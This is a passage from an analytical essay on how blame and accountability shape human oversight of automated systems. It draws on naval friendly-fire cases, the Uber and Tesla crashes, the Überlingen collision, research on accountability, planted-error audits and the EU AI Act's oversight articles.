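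However, Rogers never weighed those data against his crew's reports. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, and he left the smaller readouts to people he considered better trained to use them. His air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the climb, but did not look at it. The adviser told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. This is the best evidence for the Navy's bias towards the human that Kahn and colleagues describe. But trust in his colleagues misled the adviser, and he did not mention fearing that he would have to answer for a machine's mistake.

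Trust in machines also contributed. The identification supervisor had accepted a misleading reply from his panel. Less, who had no live data, agreed to the engagement partly because of his confidence in AEGIS. The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, according to Cox, but kept quiet because he assumed that the AEGIS ship had better information than he did. Both men were outside the *Vincennes* and deferred to its AEGIS system, which had correct data that the ship's crew was misreporting.

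The senior officers disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. Crowe thought they mattered little. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

If Crowe was right, the threshold for firing was so low that accurate information would not have saved the airliner. But Rogers held fire at 20 miles, which suggests that he was still responding to evidence. More likely, the misreadings and a low threshold together led him to fire. Suppose that accurate reports would have put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and that the mistaken ones raised it to 40 per cent. A captain who considered shooting down an airliner as bad as letting his own ship be hit would have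 held fire in either case. One who considered a hit on his ship four times as bad would fire above 20 per cent, and so would have fired only because of the mistakes.

It is unclear whether the attack on the *Stark* made Rogers more willing to fire. Fogarty included it among the grounds for the decision and wrote that the thought of it was one of the human factors, but it does not appear in the published part of Rogers's own list of reasons. Even if it was on his mind, he may have feared for his crew's lives rather than his career, since a second such attack would have threatened both. Carlson, under the same rules, saw no threat, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Rogers also had a reputation for aggression, and some officers thought he had created his own emergency by chasing the gunboats.

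The Navy punished nobody. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for passing on unchecked information, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn. Crowe found no "culpable conduct" aboard and held Iran principally responsible. His judgement deserves some caution, since he also told the press that the ship had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour. A captain comparing this case with the *Stark*'s would have noticed that the *Vincennes*'s officers kept their careers after killing 290 people, when the *Stark*'s officers had lost theirs for not firing.

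### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. An upgrade had made its AEGIS system one of the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A*. On the night of 21 to 22 December, after the *Truman*'s aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The *Gettysburg* then fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two crew members ejected. The second missed its target by one or two plane-lengths.

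The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and a shortage of fuel ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship took no part in planning the strikes, and many of the people at its consoles did not know when the aircraft would leave or return.

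Two systems should have helped them recognise friendly aircraft: Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and IFF, the electronic query that had also failed to identify the British Tornado in 2003. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening, according to the Air Force Times. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty.

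A new watch took over around the time the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. People aboard believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

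The chance that an "unknown" contact is friendly depends on how well the IFF equipment works. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, and that missiles never reply to an IFF query. If working equipment gets a reply from 99 friendly jets in 100, a silent contact has a 1 per cent chance of being friendly. If faulty equipment misses half the replies, the chance is 33 per cent. The crew could therefore have reasoned correctly from the display and still been badly wrong, because nobody had told them how unreliable the equipment was. The Navy's 1991 AEGIS manual had warned trainees about this kind of fault.

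The crew had more than the display to go on, and investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. After the first launch, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but according to the Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Investigators blamed people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They blamed the captain, Justin Hodges, most heavily, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior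 is making a mistake.

Hodges left his command about a month later. It is unclear from the published report whether he was dismissed or left in a routine change of command, because the Navy blacked out names and penalties, and naval officers use "relieved" for both. A senior official said there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved. These could range from requalification for a post to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

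The captain was blamed, but the equipment also had faults. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in AEGIS. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

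### The same responsibility, opposite errors

The two investigations judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and decided that he had. The *Gettysburg*'s investigators judged Hodges against the "totality of information" available to him and decided that he had not. Rogers would probably have failed the *Gettysburg* standard too, since a readout a few feet away showed the airliner climbing. Hodges might have escaped the heaviest criticism under Fogarty's standard, because his screens showed unknown contacts during a missile attack and his team did not correct him. A captain who expects Fogarty's standard has little to gain from checking subordinates' reports, but one who expects to be judged on all the available information has good reason to ask whether the IFF is working.

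The *Gettysburg* case fits the blame claim poorly. Its captain carried as much formal responsibility as any overseer does, yet his crew still trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks. In the terms of the error table, the jets' missing identification was a wrong output that the crew let stand. The Patriot crews made the same kind of error, which Navy doctrine supposedly discourages. The published findings do not mention fear of punishment, so the case is not evidence that blame caused the over-trust, but it does show that responsibility does not reliably prevent it.

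The *Vincennes* fits the claim only loosely. The crew acted against correct data, but most of them did not know they were doing so, and some of their mistakes began when they trusted a machine.

In both cases, a captain had a duty to protect ships from attack and very little time to decide. That duty bears on whether to fire, and only indirectly on whether to believe the system. On the *Vincennes*, the AEGIS data suggested there was no attack, so firing contradicted the data. On the *Gettysburg*, the system had failed to show that the jets were friendly, so firing was consistent with what it showed. The same readiness to fire can therefore look like distrust of automation on one ship and over-trust on another.

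If blame pushes overseers towards the decision that is easiest to defend, as it seemed to do with the tennis umpires, they will override the system when it conflicts with that decision and accept its output when it agrees. Two accidents cannot establish this, particularly because fear of death would have had the same effect as fear of blame. A better test would be to compare similar encounters before and after the *Stark* to see whether captains began to fire on less evidence, and whether it mattered if the system's data supported them.

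## When the system acts and the human answers: driver assistance and aircraft collision warnings

Unlike a captain deciding whether to fire, a driver using lane-keeping mostly has to decide whether to interrupt. The automation steers and brakes while the driver watches, and it continues what it is doing unless the driver intervenes. The law still treats the driver as the person driving. The driver is as fully responsible as the captain, but has to stay attentive for hours to a road where almost nothing goes wrong.

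*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this arrangement tends to put the blame for a failure on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. This can happen without anyone planning it. Regulators, for example, count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by that standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as autopilots took over most of the flying.

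Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the Airbus's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

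The idea describes well where blame often goes. Whether the blame is misplaced depends on how much the operator could have done, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover. But when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and months of inquiry had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot director is closer to Elish's pattern.

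### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

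| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
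| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real ones. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

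An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a different phone and that the one streaming the show was on the passenger seat.

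Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss people for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

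The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors divided responsibility more sharply. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as WAMC (2019) reported. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that without a second employee in the car, a crash had only been a matter of time.

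Elish, writing before the NTSB had finished its investigation, used the crash as a likely example of a moral crumple zone. The idea partly fits, since the only person convicted was the one nearest the accident. But she had more control than the idea suggests, because the brake worked and there was time to use it. Uber is better criticized for creating a job that people predictably do badly and then hardly checking how they did it.

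### Tesla's drivers

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, and requires the driver to supervise it constantly. When Tesla released the steering feature in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, warned that drivers could not abdicate responsibility and had to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet in a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That statement describes a moral crumple zone, although it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

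Drivers could stop paying attention even when they knew they shouldn't. Kahn and colleagues' CSET study quotes an email from Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, who tested Autopilot in 2016 and drove past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", though he added that this was not a recommended use. Weeks later, a driver who had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

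NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a feature they could use so freely, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In dozens of crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to brake or steer and did neither, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

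In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars, nearly all its cars on American roads, to update their software. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering feature, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It came with a written summary that drivers could skip. Quartz reported that by April 2024 NHTSA had opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked, after updated cars had crashed and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

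In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67 per cent of the fault for an April 2019 crash on the driver, George McGee, and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

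The verdict is not final, because Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. The trial judge refused in February 2026 to set it aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company should not pay $200 million in punitive damages when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

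The jury's verdict shows that the nearest human does not always take all the blame, but it came six years after the crash. Until then, a Tesla driver had good reason to expect to be held solely responsible.

### Why blame did not keep people watching

Vasquez risked her job and a prison sentence, and Tesla's drivers risked their lives. They may have looked away partly because any one glance was very unlikely to coincide with an emergency. Suppose that one glance at a phone in ten million does, and that the driver considers the consequences a million times as bad as the boredom the glance relieves. The expected harm to the driver is then a tenth of the benefit. Doubling the punishment raises it only to a fifth, so the driver still looks at the phone. Now suppose that a camera catches one glance in a hundred, and that being caught is only 200 times as bad as the boredom. The expected harm is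 now twice the benefit, so the driver watches the road. A mild penalty for not watching can therefore deter inattention when a ruinous penalty for crashing does not.

Uber had a penalty for operators who didn't watch the road, but it reviewed so little of its video that they were unlikely to be caught. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Tesla's suspensions also combine monitoring with a penalty, which works only if the car can tell when a driver has stopped paying attention.

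Much inattention is involuntary, which the arithmetic leaves out. The NTSB's review of the research concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. It called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems generous to someone who set up her phone before she drove off, but it fits a driver whose mind wanders after a hundred uneventful miles. Heavier blame does little to make that driver more attentive, since there is no output in view to question. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had a similar difficulty because they did not know they should doubt their identification equipment.

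This evidence does not rule out that responsibility affects drivers. Nobody has compared them with people who used the same cars without being held responsible, and who might have paid even less attention. Crash records also leave out drivers who braked needlessly for fear of blame but did not crash.

### When only one option is left

An organisation might respond to poor supervision by giving its overseers less to do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people monitored a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone met a difficulty, such as bad weather, six possible actions appeared and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two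 or one.

In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced a failure. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for it.

People given one option felt less responsible than those given two, four or six, and were more accurate. Neither responsibility nor accuracy differed significantly among the other three groups. Having a second option was apparently enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, but also to lose the benefit of the AI's help.

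Cutting six options to two did not help, even though it would have raised the chance of a correct random guess from one in six to one in two. This is probably because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and few people would have chosen those anyway. The improvement with one option is less impressive, because participants only had to press the button that the AI had left. That group rejected the remaining option in 22 of about 700 decisions. Every rejection in the first nine rounds was wrong, so participants made the results of those rounds slightly worse.

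Faas and colleagues conclude that restricting human overseers may improve safety only once it has removed the reason for having them there. An organisation that keeps such a person on and holds them answerable has built a moral crumple zone, and people in that position seem to feel less responsible. But the experiment had no real consequences and measured responsibility only after the crash, so it doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible also check less. Uber's operators could brake whenever they liked, the kind of freedom that made participants feel responsible, yet Vasquez still looked away from the road.

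### Two instructions at Überlingen

Drivers and drone operators had only one machine to deal with, but pilots may have to choose between instructions from a machine and a person. This happened on 1 July 2002 to the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet. A Swiss air traffic controller, working two screens alone at night, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-warning systems on the two aircraft, known as TCAS, issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

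The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet. All 71 people aboard died.

Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so its crew had grounds for following the controller. The Boeing's crew had equally good grounds for following TCAS. The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. If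 both had ignored TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

Since 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, has required pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft once its pilot has reported such an instruction. Giving TCAS priority makes sense here because it updates the aircraft's positions about once a second and coordinates the two aircraft directly. A crew that overrides it, even for good reasons, may steer into the path TCAS has given the other crew.

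Pilots have not always complied with TCAS instructions. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to report how pilots near Boston had responded. Only 13 per cent reacted as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Some of these pilots could probably see the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, so not every deviation was a mistake. The figures come from one area and have no earlier period for comparison, so they can't show how much the new rule changed pilots' behaviour. They do suggest that a clear rule about authority still has to be supported by training and monitoring.

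In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide. In the Tempe case, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Aircraft can be safe whether the computer or the pilot has final authority. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing, which build nearly all the large passenger aircraft in the Western world. Airbus uses *hard* limits. Pilots can manoeuvre freely up to a boundary, but in normal operation the computer will not carry out a command that would overstress the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing has traditionally used *soft* limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit.

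A hard limit stops a panicking pilot from stalling a sound aircraft, but it could also stop a pilot who has a good reason to exceed the limit. A soft limit lets either pilot exceed it. Kahn and colleagues judge both philosophies effective when the manufacturer applies them consistently in design, training and operations. Their evidence is that both makes are popular and generally safe. This is weaker than a comparison of accident rates on similar routes, but it is enough to show that neither philosophy is reckless. The difference has little to do with blame, because the pilot in command is responsible for the flight in either cockpit.

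Pilots usually stay with one type of aircraft because retraining is expensive, so they can learn how it behaves at the edge of its limits. The serious accidents that Kahn and colleagues describe happened when that knowledge failed. The two junior pilots on the Air France flight had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which normally would not let them stall, and then had to fly one that could stall.

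Boeing's failure came from adding automation to the 737 MAX that pilots did not expect. The new software, called MCAS, could push the nose down to prevent a stall. Pilots could override it, in keeping with Boeing's philosophy, but the company had not properly explained it to them. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that the pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed they would.

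## Holding overseers to a procedure and counting both kinds of error

The main alternative to both doctrines holds overseers responsible for how they checked and the organisation responsible for whether checking was possible. Rafaela Vasquez, for example, could have watched the road, but only Uber could have put a second person in her car or reviewed the video of how she worked. Overseers would face a penalty for skipping the procedure even if nothing went wrong, but not for letting an error through after following it.

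### Answering for the method or for the result

In *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), students chose which of a beer company's products should get extra marketing money. After learning that their chosen product had done badly, they divided a further budget. Students who expected to be evaluated on how they decided put less new money into the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. Overseers could similarly keep approving a system's outputs, since rejecting the latest one casts doubt on those they have already approved.

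Process accountability also helped in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). People who had to explain their method gave better calibrated probabilities, while people who had to answer for outcomes did not. With better calibration, for example, events that people called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time.

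Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability makes people more careful and self-critical only under narrow conditions. They must know in advance that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must want accuracy, care more about the process than about a particular result, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason to ask. A compliance officer who has never done the work and wants a completed form meets few of these conditions.

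Having to justify a decision can also draw attention to the wrong things. In Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people predicted students' grades from useful facts, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant ones. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight than those who did not.

The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three experiments in which people made predictions from several cues. When the effects of the cues added together, people held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for outcomes. When the meaning of one cue depended on another, the advantage disappeared. Having to explain a method encourages people to use rules they can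 state, and such rules work poorly when cues depend on each other. An experienced reviewer who senses that something looks odd, but can't say why, may get little help from a procedure.

The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy predicted better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, the forecasters regularly learned whether they had been right, and most overseers rarely do. Overseers would therefore learn less from answering for outcomes unless someone audited their decisions and gave them the results.

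Staff can also complete the paperwork for a procedure without following it. When surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world began to use a safety checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which is not a statistically significant change, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without making the checks, or Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. We can't tell which from the compliance figures, because they include every completed checklist, however carefully staff made the checks.

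### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports in 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. Under an FAA circular, AC 00-46, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA may still record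 the violation.

This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incidents that reveal a lack of competence, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits. A similar scheme for test drivers would not have helped Vasquez after the crash in Tempe, but it could have helped an Uber operator who looked up just in time and wanted to report how easily attention drifted.

Denmark offers evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected them from punishment, with exceptions such as gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish air traffic control received over 900 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone.

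Protected reports let an organisation learn about errors without changing the penalties that set an overseer's threshold. But they are a poor way to count errors, because overseers can't report mistakes they never noticed and may not think a needless override is worth reporting.

### The parts of a working procedure

If only overrides require a written reason, each one takes a fixed amount of extra work, like the work that made the online workers in Beck's study reject fewer figures. Requiring a reason for acceptances too removes the difference, but it takes much longer. In the worked example, an overseer with a d′ of 2 and equal penalties overrides about 22 of 1,000 outputs. At a minute each, writing reasons takes 22 minutes for the overrides alone and almost 17 hours for all the outputs, and people will soon be pasting in the same sentence. Requiring a reason for a random tenth of outputs,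 selected before the overseer decides, takes a tenth of the time and keeps the burden equal for overrides and acceptances.

The most useful thing for an overseer to record may be the probability that the AI is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that scoring people on whether they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice mixes up the ability to judge how likely the AI is to be right with the ability to choose sensibly given that judgement. Suppose an overseer rejects an output that turns out to be right. The choice was reasonable if the overseer's own answer was almost as likely to be right and poor if it was far less likely, but a count of wrong overrides treats both cases alike. If the overseer recorded a 30 per cent chance of error, an auditor can tell whether that estimate or the threshold for overriding needs correcting.

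Audits have to cover acceptances as well as overrides, but wrong acceptances are much harder to find. Checking all 22 overrides would uncover about 6 wrong ones. The other 978 outputs contain about 34 errors, so an auditor who checked 100 of them at random would find only three or four. If auditors review every override but only a tenth of acceptances, they find a larger share of the wrong overrides than of the wrong acceptances. If the organisation then penalises each mistake they find equally, the overseer's threshold rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and the overseer catches fewer than 3 of the 50 errors. To avoid this, auditors can sample both kinds of decision at the same rate, or the organisation can use the audits only to estimate error rates and penalise only skipped checks.

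Researchers already count both kinds of error in the laboratory. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested the effect of adding analyses written by a language model to an AI's predictions of income and reoffending, and measured wrong acceptances and wrong overrides separately. Neither measure changed significantly, nor did accuracy. An organisation that counted only one kind of error could not have told whether such an aid had helped or had just made people more or less willing to accept the AI's predictions.

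*Planted errors* measure detection directly. At airports, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. If an overseer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 81.

Planting also raises the base rate, which changes what the overseer does. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. In the worked example, an overseer who allowed for the planted errors would respond like this:

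| Errors planted per 1,000 outputs | Real errors missed (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 15.9 |

With 50 planted errors, the overseer catches about 7 more real errors but rejects about 10 more correct outputs. The test also overstates how well the overseer usually performs, because the detection rate rises from 32 to 45 per cent while it runs. Planting only 5 errors per 1,000 outputs hardly disturbs the work, but collecting 50 tests then takes 10,000 outputs.

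The organisation also has to remove every planted error before it does harm, which is easy with a picture of a gun and harder with a drug dose. People can plant only the errors they have thought of. Beck's workers caught most altered digits but missed most breaches of the reporting rules, so a test using only altered digits would have greatly overstated how many errors they caught. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend training overseers with cases known to be wrong, because a missed error in training harms nobody.

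*Protected time* can raise d′ and reduce the number of outputs that nobody really looks at. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor there, says that human oversight of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection sometimes fails because the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Suppose that two more minutes per output would raise d′ from 2 to 3. For every 1,000 outputs, that would add 33 hours of work and reduce total errors from about 40 to 21, or one fewer error for every hour and three-quarters. That is worth the time for drug doses but probably not for spam.

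Overseers also need a reason to spend time checking. In an experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* found that changing people's incentives significantly reduced overreliance on AI and improved the joint performance of person and AI. It attributes overreliance partly to how organisations reward people. If a team's bonus depends on clearing the queue, the team will probably put that ahead of checking, even when it has time to check.

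*Power to stop the system* matters only if the overseer can use it in time and without ruinous consequences. *The red flag for AI?* quotes the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data-protection authorities, which wrote in 2025 that oversight should take place while the overseer can still contest a decision or reduce its effects. Darapaneni and colleagues add that overriding the system should not harm the overseer's career. In the model, this reduces c_o, the penalty for a wrong override. Taken literally, it would reduce c_o to zero, and the threshold with it. The overseer would then stop everything that raised the slightest doubt, causing delays and needless stops for the organisation.

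Process accountability limits this problem if overseers are protected only when they stop the system after a proper check. The procedure should also state a threshold, such as stopping the system whenever an error seems more than 20 per cent likely. Without a stated threshold, nothing in the model determines when an overseer who faces no penalty for either kind of error will stop the system, so the overseer will fall back on habit or on guesses about what the manager wants.

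### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires some of these parts for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 covers the system's design, which is mainly the responsibility of the *provider*, the company that develops it. Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

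Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

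For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. Requiring two people to agree should reduce wrong acceptances and increase wrong overrides, but only if both people actually check the identification. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second person made no significant difference.

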